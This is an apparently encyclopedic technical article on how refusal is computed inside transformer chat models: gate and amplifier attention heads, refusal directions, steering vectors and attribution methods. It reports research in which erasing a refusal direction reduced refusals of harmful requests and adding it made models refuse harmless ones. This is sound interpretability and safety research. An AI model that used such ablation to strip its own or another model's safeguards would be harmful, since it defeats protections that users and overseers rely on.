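# Amplifier attention heads for refusal in transformer models and how their effect is detected and measured

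## What an amplifier head is and what signal it amplifies

A chat model's refusal results from many small computations spread over dozens of layers. An amplifier head is an attention head that contributes to the later part of this process. It strengthens a signal toward refusal but does little to start that signal on its own. Attention heads are the units, hundreds per model, through which a transformer (the neural network design behind most current language models) moves information between words. An earlier head, called the gate head, influences whether the later heads add to the refusal signal at all. The terms "amplifier head" and "gate head" come mainly from *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a study of how open-weight chat models get from recognising sensitive content to refusing.

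The term "amplifier" comes from electronics, but an attention head only partly resembles an electronic amplifier, which has an input wire, an output wire and a known gain. The head reads from and writes to a channel that every other component shares, and whether it amplifies anything depends on which signal in that channel one measures.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned in training, and each layer adds to it in two steps. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them as follows, for position $i$:

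$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The attention step at position $i$ draws on all positions up to $i$, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. Both only add to the residual stream, so a component can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. The vector that one head or MLP block adds is called its write.

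An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every position. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) gives the rest in two lines:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V\,W^O$$

The first line compares queries with keys to produce weights that sum to one for each position and determine where the head attends (the QK circuit). The second line multiplies the weighted average of the values by an output matrix, which determines what the head copies and writes (the OV circuit). Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 1,152 such heads. Researchers label them by layer and number, so L17.H17 is head 17 in layer 17.

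Before a block reads the stream, the model normalises it, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A head therefore reads the proportions of the stream more than its absolute size, and a write of fixed length has less effect once other components have added a lot to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a push toward refusal at the end of the prompt can raise the logits of the tokens that open such phrases.

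For Qwen3-8B, the path from gate to amplifier looks like this:

> Sensitive prompt → by about layer 16 the stream differs from that of a harmless counterpart → gate head L17.H17 reads the stream and adds its write → that write stays in the stream through layers 18 to 21, where other components add theirs → amplifier heads in layer 22 read the sum and write toward refusal → later layers, final normalisation, logits

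The gate in layer 17 affects the heads in layer 22 only through the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of many other components. Part of this effect may be indirect, because blocks in between can use the gate's output to compute their own.

### The refusal direction

To say that a signal "toward refusal" grows, one needs a direction in the space of activations along which to measure it. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted:

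$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at every template token that follows the user's instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate vector that most effectively changed refusal on a further set of instructions while disturbing other behaviour least. Scaling this vector to length one gives $\hat{r}$. The dot product $x \cdot \hat{r}$ gives the size of the refusal signal in a stream $x$, and the dot product of a head's write with $\hat{r}$ gives the head's contribution to that signal.

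The direction causally affects whether a model refuses. When Arditi and colleagues erased the component along this direction, the models refused fewer of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

It is less clear what the direction represents, because the two sets of instructions differ in both harmfulness and whether the models refuse them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these cases tended to cluster by harmfulness, while at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they clustered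 by whether the model refused.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the split causally. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the permitted replies. Pushing a harmless instruction's activations along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer here, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction mainly for its function, which is to elicit refusal tokens or tokens of similar meaning, a shallower effect than a decision to decline. A head described as "writing toward refusal" may therefore be promoting only those tokens.

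The similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions also depends on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared them in Llama-3.1-8B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity peaked around layer 12 and dropped in layers 20 to 28. A measurement at middle depth may therefore mix the two, and a head that appears to amplify refusal there could be strengthening the representation of harmfulness.

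A model can have more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled influenced refusal. A cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few basis vectors. Perpendicular directions turned out not to be independent, because erasing one could weaken the other in later layers through the nonlinear parts of the network. The researchers then searched for directions that don't affect each other in this way and found several. All of these were optimised toward the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

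A single direction is still useful for steering refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B the typical cosine similarity between these directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way on both harmful and benign prompts. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, also found that one dimension is enough to steer safety refusals and that several different directions work about equally well. However, even five dimensions were not enough for refusals of harmless questions when the model was instructed to refuse everything.

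Several different directions can therefore steer behaviour well. An amplifier head can add a lot along one direction and almost nothing along another, so a figure for "the refusal signal" means little unless one knows which direction was used to measure it.

### Why recognising the content does not settle the answer

Recognising sensitive content does not automatically make a model refuse, which is why gates and amplifiers matter. Part of the evidence for this comes from an earlier companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026). It uses political censorship in Chinese models as the test case because models from different laboratories respond very differently to the same questions.

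Frank trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls. They reached 100% accuracy at every layer examined. That turned out to mean nothing: probes for food versus technology did as well, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because 48 points in a space of some 4,000 dimensions are easy to separate however one labels them. The informative test holds out a whole topic. A probe trained on five sensitive topics has to classify the sixth, and there shuffled labels fall to about 50%. The true labels did far better, in models whose answers had little in common:

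| Model | Held-out probe accuracy | Accurate answers | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The answer columns come from human review of 32 Chinese-language responses per model, and one response could fall into several categories. The probe accuracies and answers are less comparable than they appear in the table, because the probes and the answers used different prompts and the accuracies are those of the best layer, which Frank picked after seeing the results. When accuracy is averaged over a fixed band of middle and late layers, it drops to 78.8% for GLM-4 and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Even so, these differences in detection are too small to explain the gap between 3% and 88% accurate answers.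 Results from GLM-Z1-9B support the same conclusion, since it gave factual answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 18.8% of the Chinese ones.

Frank calls the learned step between detecting a concept and responding to it "routing." The term describes a function inferred from what interventions change, not a module that anyone has located.

Work on harmful requests supports the same separation. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of safety pathways in the Qwen family and other models, followed six reasoning models through their answers. It reports that harmfulness stayed decodable during the reasoning, while the MLP blocks wrote strongly toward refusal mainly where the final answer begins. This is also a reason not to treat attention heads as the whole mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) adds that refusal uses little of the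 available information. In the open model OLMo, swapping more of the moral representation between runs had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single dimension of harm.

### How Frank defines gates and amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* looks for the components that carry out the routing. Its sole author, Gregory Frank, is chief scientist at the company MACE AI and personally funded the work before joining the company. Volunteers labelled the model outputs. The paper first appeared in April 2026 and reached its sixth version in October 2026. Frank examined three models in depth: Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Frank only screened the other nine, which have up to 72 billion parameters, for candidate heads.

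The experiments use matched pairs, each consisting of a sensitive prompt and a control prompt of the same form. One set has 120 pairs covering 15 Chinese political topics, with eight pairs per topic. For example, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is paired with the same question about the Berlin Wall. The other set pairs 120 harmful requests with benign counterparts. Of the harmful requests, 88 come from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing refusal, and 32 are hand-written.

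Pairing removes many differences unrelated to refusal, such as sentence structure and the general seriousness of the subject, but not all of them. The political controls omit China as well as the sensitive content, so a head that merely responds to China could also stand out. Frank concedes that mismatches may remain.

With no intervention, Qwen3-8B refused outright on only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts in the political set, according to automated labelling, and eight of those were about Tiananmen. Most of the others drew factual, evasive or slanted answers. The heads push the model toward refusal on the sensitive prompts, but it usually doesn't refuse outright.

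Frank distinguishes gate heads from amplifier heads by swapping activations between a sensitive prompt and a matched control prompt. The model first answers the control prompt, and the opening of that answer serves as the reference. Activation interchange then replaces one head's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. A head has necessity if putting its control activation into the sensitive run makes the reference opening more likely, and sufficiency if putting its sensitive activation into the control run makes that opening less likely. A head with both is a candidate gate. A head with necessity but little sufficiency is a candidate amplifier, which matters once the process is under way but has little effect when its activation is moved into a harmless run.

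On this test, the gate is L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B, L13.H7 in Phi-4-mini and L13.H2 in Gemma-2-2B. The definition concerns the likelihood of an answer. It does not cover what the head receives, what it writes, or whether its output depends on its input, although the word "amplifier" suggests all three.

### Three claims in one word

In the weakest sense of "amplify," a head amplifies refusal if it writes toward refusal. The evidence for this is that the head's write has a positive projection onto a stated refusal-related direction, or a more positive one on the sensitive prompt than on its control. Direct logit attribution measures this projection using directions taken from the output tokens. A head that passes this test is a carrier, but its write may not depend on the gate. For example, a head that adds two units toward refusal whether or not the gate is active would pass.

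A stronger claim is that the head writes more when the upstream signal is present. Observing an unmodified run cannot establish this, because two heads may write more together when both respond to something earlier. The experimenter has to change the upstream head's output and measure what the downstream head writes. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which is independent of Frank's work, swapped only the outputs of harm-detecting heads between paired harmful and neutral prompts, then measured what a second group of heads wrote along the refusal direction. In five of six models, the writes shifted with the swap in both directions. Putting neutral output in the harmful run closed 19.5 to 34.6% of the gap between the two runs, and putting harmful output in the neutral run closed 39.4 to 70.6%. Even so, a head might respond reliably to the gate while adding very little.

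The claim closest to the electronic meaning of amplification is that the head has high gain, meaning that it adds a large amount relative to the signal it receives. To measure gain, one must also measure the signal already in the stream, along the same direction, at the same position and on the same scale as the head's write. Adding two units would triple a signal of one unit but increase a signal of forty by only 5%. Frank's paper includes a guide that matches five questions to methods, but none of the questions concerns gain. Two of them, which components write toward refusal and whether the gate affects later heads, correspond to the weaker claims.

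## How a later head reads an earlier signal and strengthens it

In Qwen3-8B, the gate head L17.H17 adds a vector to the residual stream. Five layers later, L22.H7, which Frank counts among the core amplifier heads, adds another. The first vector's effect on the second depends on three steps: normalisation rescales the stream, L22.H7 distributes its attention across the positions, and its OV matrix transforms the attention-weighted input into the new vector.

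With vectors written as rows, the head's write at position $i$ is

$$w_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{x_j\odot\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)}\,W_{OV}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, $\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)$ is the root-mean-square size of the vector at position $j$, $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the normalisation, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

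A head can fail to read a signal that is in the residual stream. $W_{OV}$ is as wide as the stream, but its rank is only the head's dimension, so each head reads from and writes to a small subspace, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this subspace has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If the gate writes its signal outside the subspace that an amplifier's OV matrix reads, the amplifier cannot copy the signal, however strongly it attends to the right position.

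### Gain

Take a refusal direction $\hat r$ and let $s_j = x_j\cdot\hat r$ be the refusal signal at position $j$. The head then adds the following amount along $\hat r$ at position $i$:

$$\Delta s_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\omega_j s_j+u_j),\qquad \omega_j=\frac{(\hat r\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}\cdot\hat r}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)}$$

The OV factor $\omega_j$ is the refusal signal that comes out per unit of refusal signal that goes in, at full attention. The term $u_j$ covers everything else at position $j$ that the head turns into refusal signal. Gain compares the amount added with the amount already there:

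$$G=\frac{\Delta s_i}{s_i}$$

Suppose the last position holds a signal of 2 units, the head's attention weight from that position to itself is 0.8, and the OV factor is 0.5. If nothing else contributes, the head adds $2\times0.8\times0.5=0.8$ units, a gain of 0.4 per unit of signal.

Three such heads in successive layers multiply their effects because each reads the sum of the original signal and the earlier heads' additions. The signal goes from 2 to 2.8, then 3.92, then 5.49. Three such heads in the same layer all read the original 2 units and add 0.8 each, so the signal reaches only 4.4. Frank's core amplifiers in Qwen3-8B include both arrangements. L22.H7 and L22.H4 are in the same layer and cannot read each other's output, while L23.H2 is in the next layer and can read both.

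The arrangement also affects the result of removing a head. Without the first of the three heads in series, the signal ends at 3.92 instead of 5.49, a loss of 1.57. This is nearly twice the 0.8 that the head itself wrote. In the parallel case, the loss is exactly 0.8. A head's own write can therefore be smaller than its effect on the final signal.

Because of normalisation, a head's gain also depends on the length of the stream. If other components double that length while the refusal signal stays at 2 units, the head reads half as much of the signal. It then adds 0.4 units instead of 0.8, and its gain falls to 0.2. Three such heads in series would raise the signal only to 3.46. Doubling the whole stream, including the signal, also halves the gain. The normalised vector is unchanged, so the head still adds 0.8 units, but the signal is now 4. Because the stream tends to lengthen with depth,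 a late head needs a stronger OV map than an early one to reach the same gain.

A head that adds 0.8 units regardless of what it reads would also score 0.4 in the example. If the signal rises to 4 units while the stream's length stays fixed, the true amplifier adds 1.6 units, but the constant head still adds 0.8.

The term $u_j$ causes a different problem, because the gate's write need not point along $\hat r$. A later head could read it along another direction, such as one for harmfulness, and turn it into refusal signal. If there were only 0.1 units of refusal signal beforehand, a write of 0.8 would give a gain of 8, even though the head converted a different signal into refusal signal and did not strengthen the existing one. It therefore helps to report the signal and the write separately, as well as their ratio.

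### Two routes into a head

In the example, the attention stayed at 0.8, and the signal acted through the OV circuit, changing only what the head copied. The signal can also enter through the QK circuit and change where the head attends.

Suppose the head divides its attention between a position with 2 units of refusal signal and a position with none. If both get the same attention score, the head gives each an attention weight of 0.5 and adds $2\times0.5\times0.5=0.5$ units. If an upstream write then raises the first position's score by 1.39, softmax shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, and the head adds 0.8 units even if the content at both positions is unchanged.

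Through the QK route, an earlier head's signal alters the query if it is at the position where the later head writes, and the key if it is at a position the later head might attend to. Researchers call these cases Q-composition and K-composition. When the earlier head influences the value, they call it V-composition.

With attention fixed, the OV route is linear in the normalised input. The QK route saturates as the signal grows because attention cannot exceed 1, so in the example no upstream write can push the head above 1 unit through this route. However, the QK route can raise refusal even when the earlier head supplies no refusal signal, by redirecting attention to a position where some is already present.

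### Following an added refusal vector through the model

The most detailed evidence on which route refusal uses comes from an experiment with an artificial signal. In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added a refusal vector to the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B and traced how it reached the output. They computed each model's vector with the same difference-of-means method as Arditi and colleagues, and added it at every prompt and answer token, at layer 15 in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 20 in Qwen. The models then refused nearly all of 100 harmless requests. The researchers also tested subtracting the vector on 100 harmful requests.

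For a single head, the effect of the added vector splits off neatly. After the addition, normalisation acts on $x_j+\alpha s$, where $s$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. The numerator is a sum, so the head's write becomes

$$w_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\frac{(x_j\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j+\alpha s)}+c_i\,\mathrm{svv}(s),\qquad \mathrm{svv}(s)=(s\odot\gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

Cheng and colleagues call $\mathrm{svv}(s)$ the head's steering value vector. It depends on the weights and on $s$ but not on the prompt, which affects only the positive coefficient $c_i$. Gemma 2 normalises again after attention, which rescales the result. The dot product of $\mathrm{svv}(s)$ with a refusal direction indicates whether the head passes the added vector on as refusal signal or cancels some of it.

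The researchers compared the heads' output vectors with the output directions of tokens in the vocabulary. For L16H1 in Gemma, the closest tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding", and for L15H2 they included "NEVER" and "seriously". One of the steering vectors they tested had no recognisable tokens among its closest matches, but the heads' outputs did. At least in that case, the heads turned the vector into something closer to refusal words. A gain measured along one fixed direction can miss this change.

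Frank used different methods and also identified L15.H2 and L16.H1 in Gemma-2-2B, two of the three later heads Frank tested for dependence on the gate. If the two studies number heads the same way, an artificial vector and a natural prompt lead to some of the same heads. Some overlap is expected because both searches favour heads that influence the output.

To find the path through the whole model, Cheng and colleagues scored every connection, or edge, between an earlier component's output and a later component's input, using a gradient-based approximation to swapping activations. They kept the most important edges and reset the rest to their unsteered values. About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, measured as the difference between the logits of the steered and unsteered next tokens. The remaining edges recovered almost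 nothing by themselves.

In Gemma and Llama, the researchers repeated the analysis with two more vectors, both trained by optimisation. The cosine similarities between a model's three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Dissimilar vectors can thus act through the same heads. The heads also seem to need only part of each vector, since most of the effect remained when the researchers set 85 to 96% of the coordinates to zero.

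Few of the strongest edges ended in queries or keys. For the difference-of-means vector, the shares of top edges by destination were:

| Model | Queries | Keys | Values | MLP blocks | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.7% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 52.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 0.9% | 24.0% | 56.0% | 14.2% |

More than half of all edges in Llama and Qwen end in a query, so a shortage of candidates does not explain the low figures for queries. Weaker query edges make up 35 to 37% of the full circuits in those two models, so "almost none" holds only for the strongest edges. The table also shows the share of edges that go to MLP blocks, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely.

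They then blocked one route at a time and let the models generate answers. To freeze attention scores, they ran each step without the vector, stored the attention weights, and imposed them on the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. Two narrower interventions removed only the vector's direct effect. One subtracted the vector from the input to every head's value computation, and the other subtracted it from the input to every MLP block. The losses below are in percentage points. The model columns cover refusals induced on harmless requests, and the average also includes the test on harmful requests.

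| Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing attention scores | 3 | 11 | 5 | 8.83 |
| Freezing values | 57 | 96 | 47 | 64.00 |
| Removing the direct effect on values | 35 | 86 | 17 | 47.00 |
| Removing the direct effect on MLP blocks | 29 | 50 | 60 | 45.17 |

The losses overlap, so they cannot be added up. Freezing the values also blocks what heads pick up from other steered components, whereas the third intervention blocks only what they read from the vector itself. The average loss from the third intervention is almost three quarters as large as the loss from freezing the values. For the models as a group, much of the attention effect therefore comes from heads reading the original signal side by side, as in the parallel example, and a smaller part passes from one head to the next. Qwen is an exception. The direct effect on values accounts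 for only 17 points of its induced refusals and the direct effect on MLP blocks for 60, so attention heads alone would leave much of the amplification in Qwen unexplained.

Not every head helped. L17H6 in Gemma had a strongly negative importance score, and its steering value vector looked incoherent until the researchers flipped its sign and found tokens related to harm. In the worked example, this corresponds to a negative OV factor. With $-0.5$ in place of $0.5$, the head would remove 0.8 units. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models pack many concepts into overlapping directions, so that a vector that has the right effect on some heads has the opposite effect on others. If so, L17H6 may counteract this vector without generally opposing refusal.

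### How far the artificial signal resembles a natural one

The result on attention scores is easy to overinterpret because Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every position. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that averages identical copies of a vector gets that vector back wherever it attends, apart from differences in normalisation. A change in attention could therefore have little effect on how much of the vector the head copies.

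The uniform addition also closes off much of the QK route. Leaving out normalisation and the constant scale, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$(x_i+s)\,W_{QK}\,(x_j+s)^\top=x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top+x_iW_{QK}s^\top+sW_{QK}x_j^\top+sW_{QK}s^\top$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, and adding the same amount to every score in a row does not change the softmax output. Only the third term, which comes from the change in the query, can therefore change attention directly. Normalisation makes the cancellation inexact, and later components can still respond differently at different positions, but the direct effect of changing the keys mostly cancels in any such experiment.

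A gate head's write, in contrast, varies in size and content with what the head attends to from each position, so some positions receive more of the signal than others. A later head's attention then determines how much of the signal it picks up. The loss of 8.83 points is weak evidence about how important the QK circuit is for that kind of signal.

The evidence for the OV route carries over better. Steering value vectors are computed from the models' own weights, and they show that heads in the middle and later layers can turn a refusal direction into output that favours refusal. The steering vector is also added at suitable layers, since layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in Gemma come after Frank's gates in layers 17 and 13. But the vector is an average over many prompts and includes everything that differs between harmful and harmless requests by that layer. A single gate head contributes a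 small part of that difference, perhaps in a different direction. To imitate the gate more closely, an experiment would add the gate's average output, at its natural size, only at the positions where it normally occurs.

### Where gate and amplifier heads attend

Frank reports that in Qwen3-8B, the gate head L17.H17 concentrates its attention on the sensitive token in politically sensitive prompts, but attends to generic punctuation in matched controls with the same syntax. This pattern is consistent with a QK circuit that responds to the content and an OV circuit that then moves information from that token to later positions.

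The amplifier heads attend mostly to formatting and position tokens rather than to the content words that the gate picks out. If they strengthen a signal about the content, they must get it from somewhere other than those words.

One explanation is that earlier components have already stored a refusal signal at the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last template token clustered by whether the model refused, which makes this plausible. The gate would copy information from the sensitive word to the template tokens, and the amplifiers would read it there through their OV circuits. The amplifiers' attention could then be similar on sensitive and harmless prompts even though their outputs differed.

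The pattern also has a more ordinary explanation. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token or on punctuation by default and copy very little from it. A small share of attention on a position with a large value vector can then contribute more to the head's output than a large share on a formatting token. Attention weights alone don't show which position contributes more.

Frank did not test whether the amplifiers read a stored refusal signal at the formatting positions. The interchange experiments swap a head's activation at all prompt positions that the two prompts share, and the knockout experiments silence the gate everywhere, so neither shows where an amplifier reads its input. A direct test would swap the residual stream between the sensitive and control runs at the formatting positions only, keep the amplifier's attention fixed, and measure the change in its output.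 If the output hardly changed, that would be evidence against the stored-signal explanation.

### When attention and copying favour the same signal

A head can use both routes at once, attending more to positions where a signal is strong and copying the same signal from them. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, worked out what such a head does. Their subject is concepts such as "car" or "joy" rather than refusal. They assume a head whose two circuits both line up with one concept direction $v$:

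$$\frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\kappa\,vv^\top,\qquad W_{OV}=\lambda\,vv^\top$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the alignment in the QK circuit and $\lambda$ the strength in the OV circuit. If $s_i$ is the concept signal at token $i$, one pass through the head gives

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j A_{ij}s_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(\kappa s_i s_j)$$

and the gap between any two tokens $a$ and $b$ grows by a fixed rule:

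$$s_a'-s_b'=(1+\lambda\kappa\bar V)(s_a-s_b)$$

$\bar V$ is the variance of the signals under the head's attention, averaged as the query moves from $s_b$ to $s_a$. It is positive unless the signals are all equal, so every gap widens.

Both circuits matter because copying alone raises the signal, but the gap between tokens widens only if attention also follows the signal. Suppose two tokens have signals 2 and 1, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$. The stronger token puts 0.88 of its attention on itself and gains 0.94. The weaker one puts 0.73 on the stronger token and gains 0.87. The signals become 2.94 and 1.87, and the gap grows from 1 to about 1.07. With $\kappa=0$, attention is uniform, both tokens gain 0.75, and the gap stays at 1. With $\lambda=0$, the head writes nothing.

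Although the gap between the two signals widened, their ratio fell from 2 to 1.58 because the weaker token copied mostly from the stronger one. Goldberg and colleagues prove that with enough repetitions, attention settles on the most extreme tokens, and tokens on the same side then become nearly equal in relative terms.

They checked the theory with heads constructed from explicit weight matrices, with head dimension 8, acting on 200 artificial tokens of 16 dimensions each. They applied the same head 100 times and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. Raising $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ together made attention concentrate sooner and the gap grow faster at first, until the equalising effect took over. When they held both at 0.1 and added interfering structure to the two circuits, the gap grew more slowly and sometimes shrank temporarily.

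Heads with this double alignment also exist in trained models. Goldberg and colleagues passed concept directions through the weights of an image model, a text-embedding model and a Llama vision-language model, and compared the results with 5,000 random directions for each head. Every concept had at least one aligned head in every model they tested, with a median of six. They then removed heads in order of alignment and measured the gap between the tokens with the highest signals and typical tokens. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing heads in this order shrank the gap more than removing the same number in random order.

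These experiments show one way attention can amplify a signal, but the amplified gap is between tokens of one input, while Frank's amplifiers concern the difference between two prompts at the position where the answer begins. The constructed heads also lack normalisation, so their signals can grow without limit. Connecting this mechanism to refusal would require passing a refusal direction through the QK and OV circuits of heads such as L22.H7 and checking whether both results are positive. The attention patterns don't settle this, because formatting tokens could carry a strong refusal signal or hardly any.

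### What the weights alone can show

Passing a direction through a head's weights requires choosing the direction first. Composition scores avoid that choice by comparing the weights of two heads directly. The best-known score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the earlier head's OV matrix $W_1$ by the matrix $W_2$ through which the later head reads:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

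The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix for V-composition and its QK matrix for Q- and K-composition, read from the query side and the key side respectively. A high score means the later head is sensitive to directions in which the earlier head writes strongly.

Such scores can help find real connections between heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) traced one known case of query composition and one of value composition to signals of only one or two dimensions, and could control those signals through interventions. The same search found no comparable signal for key composition.

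However, the rankings depend heavily on the measure of overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score, and that rescaling the weights can change it. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces. For GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, which a researcher looking for a gate and its amplifiers would examine first, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. The kernel recovered known connections between heads more clearly than the composition score did.

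Neither measure has a sign, so an amplifier and a counter-refusal head that read the same upstream write equally well can get the same score, even though the first adds to the refusal signal and the second subtracts from it. The projection kernel for values also leaves out the later head's output matrix, so it measures what the head can read but not what it writes.

The weights also don't show whether the model uses a connection. Mechanistic Validity's *B04 — Weight Alignment*, part of an online guide to testing claims about circuits, treats alignment as necessary for two heads to work in sequence but warns that the aligned directions may never be active together on relevant inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* partly addresses this by giving more weight to directions in which real activations vary. Even then, the two heads could be active on the same prompts while the later one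 gets its input from elsewhere. A composition score also omits indirect paths through the blocks between the two heads. Frank's methods all run the model on prompts, and a composition score for L17.H17 and L22.H7 could at most add that the weights contain a direct path between them.

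## Scoring what each head writes with direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much the vector a head writes on a real prompt raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens, whereas composition scores describe what two heads could do given the right input. DLA can score every head with one run of the model per prompt. Because it takes so little compute, it is a good first step for researchers who don't yet know which heads to examine.

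### From a write to a score

DLA works because the residual stream is a sum of writes. It looks at the final stream $x$ at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. The logit of a token $t$ is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's unembedding vector $u_t$:

$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{x\odot\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\cdot u_t$$

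$\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ depends on all the writes together. DLA computes it once, for the full stream, and divides every write by that number, treating it as a constant so that the logit splits into one term per component. Normalising each write separately would be less useful because it would make small and large writes the same size.

The next ingredient is a direction that stands for refusal. Frank averages the unembedding vectors of a fixed set $R$ of refusal tokens and subtracts the vector of an answer token $a$:

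$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}u_t-u_a$$

To choose $a$, Frank lets the model answer the control prompt and takes the first meaningful token of that answer. Each matched pair therefore has its own direction, which applies to both of its prompts. A head $h$ with write $w_h$ gets the score

$$A_h=\frac{w_h\odot\gamma}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\cdot d$$

on each prompt, and the final score is the difference between the two:

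$$\Delta_h=A_h^{\text{sensitive}}-A_h^{\text{control}}$$

As an example, take a stream with only three dimensions and the direction $(1,-1,0.5)$. After scaling, the head's write is $(0.4,-0.1,0.2)$ on the sensitive prompt and $(0.1,0.1,0)$ on the control:

$$A^{\text{sensitive}}=0.4+0.1+0.1=0.6,\qquad A^{\text{control}}=0.1-0.1+0=0$$

On the sensitive prompt, the head raises the refusal logits by 0.6 relative to the answer token's logit. If $R$ contained a single token, this would multiply the ratio of that token's probability to the answer token's probability by about 1.8.

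Subtracting the control prompt's score removes the contribution of whatever the head writes regardless of content. A head that adds 0.6 on both prompts gets a final score of 0. The cancellation is only approximate, because each prompt has its own $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$. If $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ were 20% larger on the control prompt, the same write would score 0.5 there, leaving a difference of 0.1.

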